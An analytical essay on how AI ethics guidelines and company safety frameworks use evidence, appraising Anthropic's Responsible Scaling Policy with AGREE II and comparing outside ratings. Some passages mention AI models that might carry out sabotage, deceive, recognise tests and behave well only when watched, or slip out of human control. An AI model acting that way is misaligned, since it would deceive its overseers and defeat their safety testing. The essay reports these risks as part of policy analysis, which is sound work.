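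The first researchers to survey AI ethics guidelines mostly recorded who wrote them and which values they included. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena published a scoping review of the field in 2019. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines and found privacy and fairness in 18, transparency in 16 and explainability in 10.

### What evidence guideline writers cite

*Understanding use of evidence in AI ethics guidelines development* (Knight, 2025) examines how people write AI ethics guidelines. Knight took up the question after being given the job of writing a research ethics guideline and finding no well-established method to follow.

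Knight's searches found 592 distinct items, including 182 from four earlier reviews of AI ethics documents, one of them by Jobin and colleagues. To be included, a document had to help readers apply principles, not just list them. The final sample included only 14 of the 182. Many of the others were policy recommendations, plans for adopting AI, or statements of principle with little explanation. Knight's other searches added 33, for a total of 47 guideline sets, each made up of a guideline and any companion documents.

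Of these 47 guidelines, 37 (79%) included some statement about how they were developed. These statements were typically a paragraph or two long, and many mentioned only a working group or committee. Knight then recorded which parts of each guideline were linked to evidence.

| Part of the guideline | Sets that described evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The guideline as a whole | 33 (69%) |
| The principles chosen | 14 (29%) |
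| The context, such as why people need the guideline | 11 (23%) |
| Strategies for acting on the principles | 10 (21%) |

(The percentages seem to use a total of 48 instead of 47, which makes almost no difference.)

The last row is the most worrying because strategies are the practical part of a guideline and the part that research can most easily test. Knight found strategies in 41 of the 47 sets, but only about a quarter of those described any evidence specifically for them. Some of the 33 general descriptions may cover the strategies too, but readers can't tell which advice came from a review of studies and which from a discussion in a meeting.

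Consultation was the most common source of evidence. Writers consulted stakeholders for 19 of the sets and experts for 16, and held expert workshops for 15. Experts or a committee developed 11 sets. Ten sets mentioned systematic reviews, although Knight couldn't always tell how formal these were. Only one mentioned testing its approaches empirically.

These figures have several limits. Knight did the searching and coding alone, between January and May 2023, and considered only documents in English. The study focused on research and education, and some searches were for research ethics guidelines in general, so the 47 sets aren't all about AI. Knight also did not judge rigour, so consulting thousands of people and emailing three colleagues would both count as consulting stakeholders.

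Arbelaez Ossa, Milford and colleagues (2024), in *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, analysed eight guidelines on AI in health care, most of them from 2021. In their view, none was critical enough of the assumption that AI benefits medicine, even though most medical AI systems were not yet in everyday clinical use. Regulators expect a drug company to show that a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the guideline writers mostly assumed AI's benefits without asking for evidence and went on to discuss how to manage the risks. Only the World Health Organization (WHO), and to some extent the OECD, asked whether health services should use AI at all.

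Knight noticed something similar in a smaller group of openly licensed guidelines. Those on AI largely treated the ethical challenge as how to get the most benefit from the technology, which leaves little room for deciding not to use it. Much ethical advice depends on the factual claim that AI will improve care.

### What counts as evidence in ethics

WHO's guideline handbook has detailed rules on evidence for technical guidelines, such as those on which treatment works best, but it doesn't cover ethics guidelines, such as those on when it is acceptable to isolate tuberculosis patients. In 2017 WHO commissioned a discussion paper on how to fill this gap. The result was Klingler and Mertz's *REIGN Framework* ("Use of Research Evidence to Inform Guidance regarding Normative-ethical Topics"). WHO has not given it final approval, and Klingler and Mertz offer it as a starting point for discussion.

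One definition of evidence is based on its role in an argument. Roughly, a piece of information is evidence if it meets the standards of some field of knowledge well enough to support a central premise in an argument about what to do. Both trial results and philosophical arguments can qualify.

Klingler and Mertz distinguish *empirical evidence*, which is information about how things are, from *normative evidence*, which is information about what people should do or what is valuable. Normative evidence includes principles, ethical problems and arguments for or against an action. The two are easy to confuse. A survey finding that most ethicists oppose a practice is empirical evidence about what ethicists believe. Their reasons for opposing it are normative evidence, and a committee would have to judge whether those reasons are sound.

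#### An example: explaining automated decisions

Suppose a guideline recommends that organisations explain automated decisions to the people affected. A simple argument for this would be:

1. People should be able to understand and challenge decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Explanations help people do this.
3. So organisations should explain their automated decisions.

The first premise is a value judgment, so one can support it with arguments about autonomy or fairness but not with an experiment. The second is a factual claim that could be false. For example, a bank might send a rejected loan applicant an explanation that is too technical to follow, or one that is easy to follow but leaves out the real reason.

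Researchers could test this by randomly giving some rejected applicants an explanation and others only a refusal, then comparing how many in each group successfully challenged a mistaken decision. As with a medical treatment, they would also need to look for harms. For instance, explanations might make people more willing to accept wrong decisions, and under GRADE, researchers would rate the certainty of the evidence for that outcome separately.

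If the trial found no benefit, the value in the first premise would be unaffected, but the committee would have to find another way to serve it, perhaps by giving people the right to have a human review the decision.

However, some people think that organisations owe others an explanation as a matter of respect, whether or not it helps them. On that view the trial is irrelevant, because the recommendation never depended on the second premise. Guideline writers should make clear which argument they are relying on, because the claim that explanations empower people needs evidence.

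A real guideline involves more than one argument, so Klingler and Mertz divide the work into five questions. Their *REIGN Toolkit* (2021) lists the kinds of evidence that could help with each one. Here is how the questions might apply to explanations:

| Question for the committee | Applied to explanations | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which basic principles should guide action? | Do autonomy and fairness both matter here? | Normative |
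| What do the main terms mean? | Does "explanation" mean an account of how the system works, or the reasons for one decision? | Both |
| Which ethical problems need guidance? | How many people receive decisions they can't understand, and what happens to them? | Both |
| Which strategies might help? | What have organisations tried, such as written reasons or human review? | Empirical |
| Why recommend one strategy over another? | What are the arguments for explanations, do they have the expected effects, and what would get in the way? | Both |

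A committee doesn't have to commission research on all five. Klingler and Mertz suggest asking whether the question is still open, whether the members already have the expertise or can find an existing review, and whether the likely benefit of more evidence justifies the cost.

This division of work makes it easier to judge Knight's finding that guideline writers rely heavily on consultation. AGREE II gives credit for consulting the people affected, but a guideline based only on consultation would score low on its search for evidence. Klingler and Mertz don't rank consultation below literature reviews, because it can reveal values and problems that academics have missed.

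Consultation is a sensible way to find out whether people want explanations and why, but a poor way to find out whether explanations would help them catch mistakes. A guideline writer who consulted widely may therefore have good evidence for the principles but very little for the strategies.

### Can ethics be evidence-based?

Some philosophers object to this approach. Goldenberg (2005), in *Evidence-based ethics?*, argued that bioethicists should reject "evidence-based ethics" because the evidence-based movement reaches agreement by pushing moral debate aside and treating statistics as decisive. On this view, bioethicists who turn to data to escape a diverse society's disagreements about values leave the moral question unanswered and give up their job of answering it.

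A statement about what ought to be done can't follow from facts alone, a point usually credited to David Hume. Klingler and Mertz accept this, and so does Strech (2008) in *Evidence-based ethics*. But Strech argues that nobody has to derive values from facts, because people first decide which values matter, and those values determine which facts they need. If a committee has already agreed that a medical procedure should benefit patients, good studies of its benefits bear directly on whether to recommend it.

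Strech thinks that the decision requires both facts and value judgments. A principle such as "do no harm" gives little guidance until someone knows what causes harm in the situation at hand. Those facts can't settle the decision alone, because someone must also judge how much the harm matters compared with, say, a patient's freedom to choose.

This seems right and answers the strongest version of the objection, but Goldenberg's practical worry remains because values can influence the research itself. A bank might test its explanations by asking customers how satisfied they are, while a consumer group might count how many wrong decisions people manage to overturn. Both could run excellent trials and reach opposite conclusions. Their disagreement would be about which outcome matters, and neither set of results could resolve it.

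Strech also cautioned that calling a decision "evidence-based" gives it authority, which people can misuse if they haven't agreed on what counts as good evidence. Even in medicine, experts who reviewed the research on breast cancer screening had disagreed about whether its benefits were evidence-based. The problem was worse in ethics because much of its empirical research consists of interviews and surveys, for which there were no generally accepted quality standards.

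Strech therefore advised against using the term "evidence-based ethics" until such standards existed. In the meantime, people facing an ethical decision should look for all relevant studies and consider whether each is valid, whether it applies to their situation, and how much it matters for the decision.

Researchers have since worked on the missing standards, but progress has been slow. A 2014 article, *Research across the disciplines*, set out a road map for quality criteria in research that combines empirical study with ethical argument. In *Current state of ethics literature synthesis*, Mertz, Kahrass and Strech (2016) observed that modern standards for health care decisions still relied solely on "eminence-based input" for ethics, meaning the views of respected people. *Systematic reviews of empirical literature on bioethical topics* reports that only 24% of 84 reviews of normative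 literature described how their authors had appraised quality.

Ethical arguments are hard to appraise partly because the usual methods don't transfer well to them. A reviewer can check whether a trial assigned people at random, but there is no equivalent check for an argument about dignity. Mertz (2019), in *How to tackle the conundrum of quality appraisal in systematic reviews*, analysed three possible strategies and found problems with each. Klingler and Mertz suggest asking whether an argument is logically sound and whether the search continued until no new arguments turned up. In 2025, *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* reported that there were still no agreed criteria, so it introduced its own checklist, which includes whether an argument refers to empirical data when it makes descriptive claims.

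Methods for judging whether an intervention works are well developed, and using them doesn't require agreement on how to grade a moral argument. A committee that recommends human oversight because it prevents errors can cite studies of how well people catch a system's errors, or admit that it has none. Yet when Klingler and Mertz (2022) introduced their framework in *Towards evidence-based ethics guidelines*, they noted that many ethics guidelines don't make clear what evidence supports each recommendation.

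### Do codes of ethics change what developers do?

Anyone who publishes an ethics guideline presumably hopes it will affect people's behaviour. The idea that guidelines do this is also a factual premise, and a few researchers have tested it.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the best-known experiment. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer.

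The researchers randomly assigned 78 of the participants to read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, along with a short version of the code. The other 90 read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, many based on questions that real programmers had posted online. One was based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

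The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals.

Other writers soon turned this into a stronger claim. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a preprint of the survey described earlier, Hagendorff said the main finding was that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that they don't change how tech professionals behave. According to *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), developers "had not changed their ways of working at all". But McNamara and colleagues only asked people what they would do in imaginary situations, rather than observing them at work, and they list this as a limitation.

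The sample was also small, as the researchers point out. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 19 percentage points when opinions are evenly split. For the students, it is about 25 points. The experiment could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose a particular action, compared with 50% of those without it. With 11 questions, a gap that large may well be due to chance, but the experiment can't rule out a real effect.

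Participants in the control group had just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general reminder. It didn't compare the code with no mention of ethics.

In GRADE's terms, this randomised experiment has two clear weaknesses, imprecision and indirectness, which would probably reduce its rating to low certainty. McNamara and colleagues also cite mixed results from other fields: six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two with no significant effect. They based their design on one of those two. A fair summary of their result is that nobody has shown that the ACM code works, not that codes of ethics don't work.

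When asked about related news stories, nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them said they would build software to cheat a test. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to build it. McNamara and colleagues suggest from this incidental finding that well-known cases might influence developers more than a code does. But the students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

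Later experiments have looked at what people build as well as what they say. In *Biased Programmers?*, researchers randomly assigned about 400 AI engineers to conditions that varied their incentives, their training data, and their awareness or technical knowledge of AI ethics. Each engineer developed an algorithm to predict people's performance in maths. The researchers then checked 8.2 million predictions against the true scores of 20,000 people.

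One study found that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. This is more direct evidence than a questionnaire because the study measured the predictions that would affect people. It suggests that guideline writers may achieve more by asking for better data than by asking engineers to be mindful of bias. However, the study didn't test a published ethics code, and it covered only one task, predicting maths scores.

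*Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows* (Li and Toxtli-Hernández, 2026) reports an experiment that added short ethics prompts at key moments in a web tool for building machine-learning models, then measured how fair the resulting models were. Such prompts are appealing because they reach people while they are making decisions, but with 34 participants the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

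Some ethical instructions are now written for AI systems. Developers who use AI coding agents often write configuration files that tell the agents how to behave in a project. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) studied 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 39% of the files contained statements related to ethics, mostly on accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. These statements focused mainly on developers and others involved in the project, whereas public ethics guidelines aim to protect users and society.

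Nobody has yet tested whether agents follow these instructions. Testing this should be easier than it was with human developers, because a researcher can give an agent the same task hundreds of times, with and without the ethics statements, and inspect the code it writes.

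## AGREE II's questions put to one company's safety framework

AGREE II is harder to apply to company safety frameworks than to ethics guidelines. It was designed for committees that advise doctors on how to treat patients with a known condition. In a safety framework, a company makes rules for itself, many of them for models that don't exist yet, and the people at risk are the general public.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a useful test case because outside groups have rated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, above other AI companies on safety. Any gaps are therefore unlikely to come from picking a weak example. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

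The AGREE II manual tells appraisers to include companion documents in the appraisal, and this policy has several. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, assess the dangers of its models. This section offers one illustrative reading of these documents. It gives no domain scores or total, which would be misleading because AGREE II needs several appraisers working independently.

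### The policy and its 2026 revision

The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It has four thresholds, each describing AI systems that would call for stronger protections.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its current protections, such as filters on dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
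| AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers |
| People rely heavily on AI that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models won't do this |
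| AI could automate or dramatically speed up research, above all AI research | Complete ambitious security projects, keep logs of AI development and publish reports with outside review | Make strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic intends to follow its own plan whatever its competitors do. The recommendations in the last column are more demanding, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

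This split was the main change in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Under the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the required safeguards in place and check that they were sufficient.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. One was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

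The second reason was that governments had moved slowly, and the third was that no company could provide some of the safeguards alone. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND described its highest level of security for AI models as not currently possible and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

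The first reason is weaker than it looks. Anthropic says that in ambiguous cases it took the cautious option and added the safeguards. The old rule therefore still worked for the company's own models. The ambiguity did weaken its case to other companies and governments that they should act. That is disappointing, but it doesn't by itself justify a looser commitment.

The third reason is stronger, since a promise to do the impossible isn't much use. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. On this view, keeping the promise could make the world less safe.

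Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the wider strategy. He argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), in which competitors copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. His evidence comes mostly from experience. He reports that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in it. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced them, but nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. Amodei also accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

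### Scope, and the public in place of patients

The items on scope and purpose fit the framework surprisingly well. To score well on the second item, a guideline must specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has all four, although some are in footnotes. The population is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The intervention is the AI model, and the comparison is a world with only the best models of 2023. The outcome is a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

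The sabotage threshold is much vaguer. It applies to systems that people rely on "highly" and that have a "moderate" capacity for independent action and deception, so two appraisers could easily disagree about whether a given model meets it.

The third item is about the population a guideline applies to. In medicine, the patients who receive a treatment are also the people it might harm. A safety framework applies to models, but the victims could be anyone, so appraisers need to ask separately which models, threats and victims it covers. Anthropic's policy covers all its public models and some it uses only internally. None of its four thresholds is about cyberattacks, and the policy gives no reason for this, although Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will include its criteria for choosing threats.

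Under stakeholder involvement, a guideline should name the members of its development group and state their expertise and roles. Anthropic names only positions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. The intended users are easier to identify. They are mainly Anthropic, but also other developers and policymakers.

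The fifth item, on seeking the views of patients or the public, matters more here than in medicine. Patients can usually refuse a drug they think is too risky, but members of the public can't refuse the risk from someone else's use of an AI model. Consulting them beforehand is therefore one of the few ways to take their wishes into account.

Anthropic doesn't describe any consultation that asked people how much risk they would accept, and in exchange for what. It did clarify two passages in April 2026 after readers found them unclear, but that feedback was about wording rather than acceptable risk.

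### Rigour of development, item by item

| Item | Does it fit a safety framework? | How well do Anthropic's documents cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Search for evidence | After rewording | Hardly at all |
| 8. Criteria for selecting evidence | After rewording | Hardly at all |
| 9. Strengths and limitations of the evidence | Yes | Well, for some risks |
| 10. Method for reaching recommendations | Yes | Partly |
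| 11. Benefits and harms | After rewording | Partly |
| 12. Link from evidence to recommendations | Yes | Partly |
| 13. Outside review | Yes | Partly, and mainly for Risk Reports |
| 14. Updating | Yes, with an addition | Well, but with no timetable for the policy |

**Item 7.** A clinical committee can name the databases it searched, but that isn't enough for an AI company, because much of its evidence comes from tests it runs on its own models. The company could still search for outside evidence, such as research on past attempts to make biological weapons, in a way that others could repeat. Neither the policy nor the announcement of version 3.0 describes such a search.

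**Item 8.** A company that runs its own tests may unintentionally give more weight to reassuring results. Stating in advance which results will count can help prevent this. Anthropic used to specify some of its tests ahead of time, but in October 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often.

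This point has some merit, since The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest tests of AI research ability no longer detect improvements. But Anthropic could state before each round of testing which results would change its mind, as medical researchers register a trial before they run it.

The documents are strongest on **Item 9**. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the case that its models won't cause a catastrophe through misaligned goals as a series of numbered claims, followed by a section on limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's arguments on automated research and on weapons are less formal.

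The numbered claims show where an argument might fail. For example, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about, and supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the company's alignment assessment and its experience with earlier models could both be falsely reassuring.

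Anthropic's model report for Claude Fable 5.1 also rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

**Item 10.** The policy describes who makes decisions. Company experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the Board and the Trust must also approve the report. AGREE II also gives credit for reporting how much the group agreed, which Anthropic doesn't promise to do.

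**Item 11.** Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether a model's benefits justify its risks. But the policy itself also depends on a judgment about benefits and harms: that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Under AGREE II, a framework should include supporting data on both, and Anthropic gives none for this judgment. The judgment may be right, but it is a prediction about a situation that Anthropic fears and acknowledges has not yet arisen.

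**Item 12.** The table of thresholds links each danger to a response but doesn't link the response to evidence. One way to reach the threshold for automated AI research is for the rate of progress to double, which Anthropic defines carefully. If a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective scale (computing power multiplied by efficiency), a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase. Readers can't find out why the threshold is a doubling rather than, say, a 50% speed-up. If the number comes from expert judgment, then under AGREE II the company should say so.

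**Item 13.** The policy doesn't mention any outside review of its own text. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it didn't do so for the August report.

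Anthropic has arranged some reviews voluntarily. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of the February report. METR, a research group that tests AI models, saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators inside the company and plans to give them access similar to employees'.

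The timing of outside review is a weakness because a review may come too late to affect a decision. The policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment, starting up to a week after the Board and the Trust receive the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished earlier in future.

**Item 14.** Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, with a log of the changes. Anthropic has set no fixed date or trigger for the next revision, but few clinical guidelines change this often.

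However, frequent updates aren't always an improvement, because a company can relax a rule it is close to breaking. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new weapons. It had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for rare experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic judged in the August Risk Report that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

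The change went in both directions. The older wording, still used in Anthropic's Roadmap, refers to weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new threshold includes weapons comparable to it. Anthropic says the revision better matches the threat it is concerned about. AGREE II gives credit for having an update procedure but has no item on whether an update makes the advice stricter or looser, which readers of a safety framework need to know.

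### Rules for situations that haven't happened

In the AGREE II manual's example of a clear recommendation, doctors know which children have an ear infection, which drug to give and for how long. A company writing a safety framework, by contrast, has to decide what it will do if a future model has a dangerous ability, often before anyone has built the safeguards. A rule like this needs evidence that the company can detect the ability, and separate evidence that its response would work.

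The first clarity item in AGREE II covers whether recommendations are specific. Some of Anthropic's thresholds are specific, but the main action it recommends is to make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what a good risk assessment is, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge the arguments. Until they do, Anthropic judges its own. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to this and sees almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

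Item 16, on presenting the options for managing a condition, needs more rewriting. A company's options include releasing a model, limiting who can use it, delaying it or abandoning it. Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that has passed the threshold for automated research:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
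- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until it matches their overall protections.

Suppose instead that one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Neither promise covers this case, even though it is the kind of race that worries people most. The omission is deliberate, since it follows from Anthropic's argument about pausing unilaterally. The company could still go ahead, but it would have to discuss its competitors and its own contribution to the risk.

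Anthropic can always be more cautious than its rules require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. This is some evidence that its intentions are serious, but outsiders can't rely on it because the company may choose not to pause again.

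AGREE II's applicability items fit with little change. Anthropic is unusually open about the barriers it faces, and its Roadmap gives practical steps, but the policy includes little about costs. For monitoring, Anthropic commits to having an outside party review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. In 2024 it published a list of its own lapses, including tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance.

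Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how well its public goals work as audit criteria. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters more effectively than the outsiders it pays to do so. By October its automated system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. The goal and the result were clear, although Anthropic designed the test and judged the results itself.

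Anthropic did less well on its goal of keeping its models in line with their published principles. It tested its own arguments less extensively than it had intended and retired the goal that October. It says it is still considering which goals would work best.

### Independence when a company writes its own rules

Item 22 of AGREE II requires a statement that the funder's views did not influence the guideline. Anthropic could never honestly make that statement about its safety policy, because it pays for the policy, writes it and has to follow it. A score of 1, the lowest, would be correct, but every framework a company writes for itself would get the same score, so the item wouldn't help readers compare them.

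A better question is whether people with nothing to gain from a release can find out about a problem and stop it. The policy has useful protections: employees can report breaches anonymously, Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public, and at least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full.

Item 23, on competing interests, needs no rewording. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. It has no similar rule for the executives who approve the reports, and it doesn't list their interests. A chief executive would normally have a stake in the company, but a member of a guideline committee would have to declare such an interest.

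Most of the 23 items need only small changes, such as replacing "health question" with "risk". The following need more.

| Item | A possible rewording for safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| 3. Population | Which models, threats and possible victims does the framework cover, and which does it leave out? |
| 5. Views of the population | How did the company find out what risks the public would accept, and what did it change as a result? |
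| 7. Search | Where did the company look for evidence about threats and safeguards, including evidence against its own view? |
| 8. Selection | Did it state before testing which results would show that a model had crossed a threshold? |
| 11. Benefits and harms | What evidence does it give on the effects of releasing, delaying or withholding a model? |
| 14. Updating | Does it state whether each change makes the rules stricter or looser, and why? |
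| 16. Options | What could the company do at each threshold, and what would lead it to choose each option? |
| 22. Funder's influence | Who can block a release without having a financial interest in it? |

Small differences in how a question is worded could change the results a lot. If the last question were "Does the company have an independent oversight body?", Anthropic could get full marks for having the Trust. It would get a lower score on the version in the table, because the policy requires the Trust's approval only when the company's case depends heavily on the risks from its competitors.

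## Outside ratings of company safety frameworks

AGREE II needs so much rewording for safety frameworks that it may be easier to use a tool made for them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, designed one in 2024, and others have since scored companies using their own methods. Even the highest-rated companies get low marks. The raters also disagree about some companies, and they publish too little for readers to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the raters.

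### GovAI's rubric

Alaga and colleagues proposed their rubric for grading safety frameworks when only four companies had published one. Graders rate a framework on each of seven criteria, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), guided by 21 indicators.

| Criterion | What graders judge | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
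| Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins, overlapping methods, stress tests, revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible can do the job | Access to resources, autonomy |
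| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Whether third parties check the framework | Expert review, audits of how the company implements it |

The credibility criterion comes closest to GRADE. Graders first look for a causal pathway, an explanation of how the framework would keep risks down. For example, a company might test whether its model can help with biological weapons, add filters if the model passes a threshold, and expect the filters to stop nearly everyone who asks for such help. This plan could fail if the tests miss the ability, the threshold is in the wrong place, or people get around the filters.

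Graders then check for empirical evidence for the pathway, such as controlled experiments or case studies. They also consider whether experts find the pathway believable, but Alaga and colleagues treat this as a weaker sign because experts may be biased. GRADE's raters are similarly cautious about expert opinion. Alaga and colleagues also warn that evidence from other fields might not apply to AI, a problem known in GRADE as indirectness.

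A company can't earn a high credibility grade just by copying its competitors' best practices. Alaga and colleagues say the ideal framework might bar a company from training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

Unlike GRADE, which separates the size of an effect from the certainty of the evidence for it, the credibility criterion combines the two. A framework could therefore get an F either because nobody has tested its safeguards or because good tests have shown that they fail. Readers couldn't tell from the F alone whether the company should test its safeguards or replace them.

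Alaga and colleagues graded only hypothetical frameworks, five in all, so their sample grades don't show whether two graders would agree. The researchers expected some inconsistency because qualities like robustness are hard to measure and the middle letter grades are hard to tell apart.

They also advised against giving a single overall grade. Suppose an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would average 3.6, which is between a C and a B, even though following it would do little to reduce risk. One alternative they suggest is to multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, the three categories that contain the seven criteria. Under that formula, a zero for effectiveness makes the whole score zero. (They also attach a weight to each category, but in a product the weights change every framework's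 score by the same factor and can't affect the ranking.)

The paper describes three ways to use the rubric. Researchers could survey independent experts, ideally more than 20. They could run a Delphi study, in which experts grade a framework, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and grade it again. Or a company could let auditors read confidential documents and interview its staff. An audit would reveal the most, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

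### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a French risk management nonprofit, released ratings based on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). That December, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) described the method in full and scored the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit. The overall scores below come from a later revision of the paper unless otherwise stated.

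The criteria come from risk management in established high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (reducing them with safeguards), and governance. Each criterion gets one of seven scores.

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the subject |
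| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject |
| 25% | It covers part of the subject, with few details |
| 50% | It gives adequate information but has important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail and has minor gaps |
| 90% | It is comprehensive, and the approach looks mature |
| 100% | It is exemplary |

The companies' totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. This "peer ceiling" is a useful benchmark because every commitment behind it already appears in some company's framework. The median company could triple its score by adopting those commitments.

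The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for governance, where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this could be a problem of adoption, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, perhaps because the methods needed to do it well don't exist yet.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is not one of the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). For instance, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, is the only one with a formal management committee for AI risk. The leading developers might be able to learn from these companies, although it is easier to make ambitious promises about dangerous models if you aren't close to building one.

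Several gaps are nearly universal:

- No company states in numbers how much risk it is willing to impose on society.
- Nine of the 12 score 0% for looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the others score at most 10%.
- None promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.
- The median score for safeguards against losing control of AI systems is 6%.

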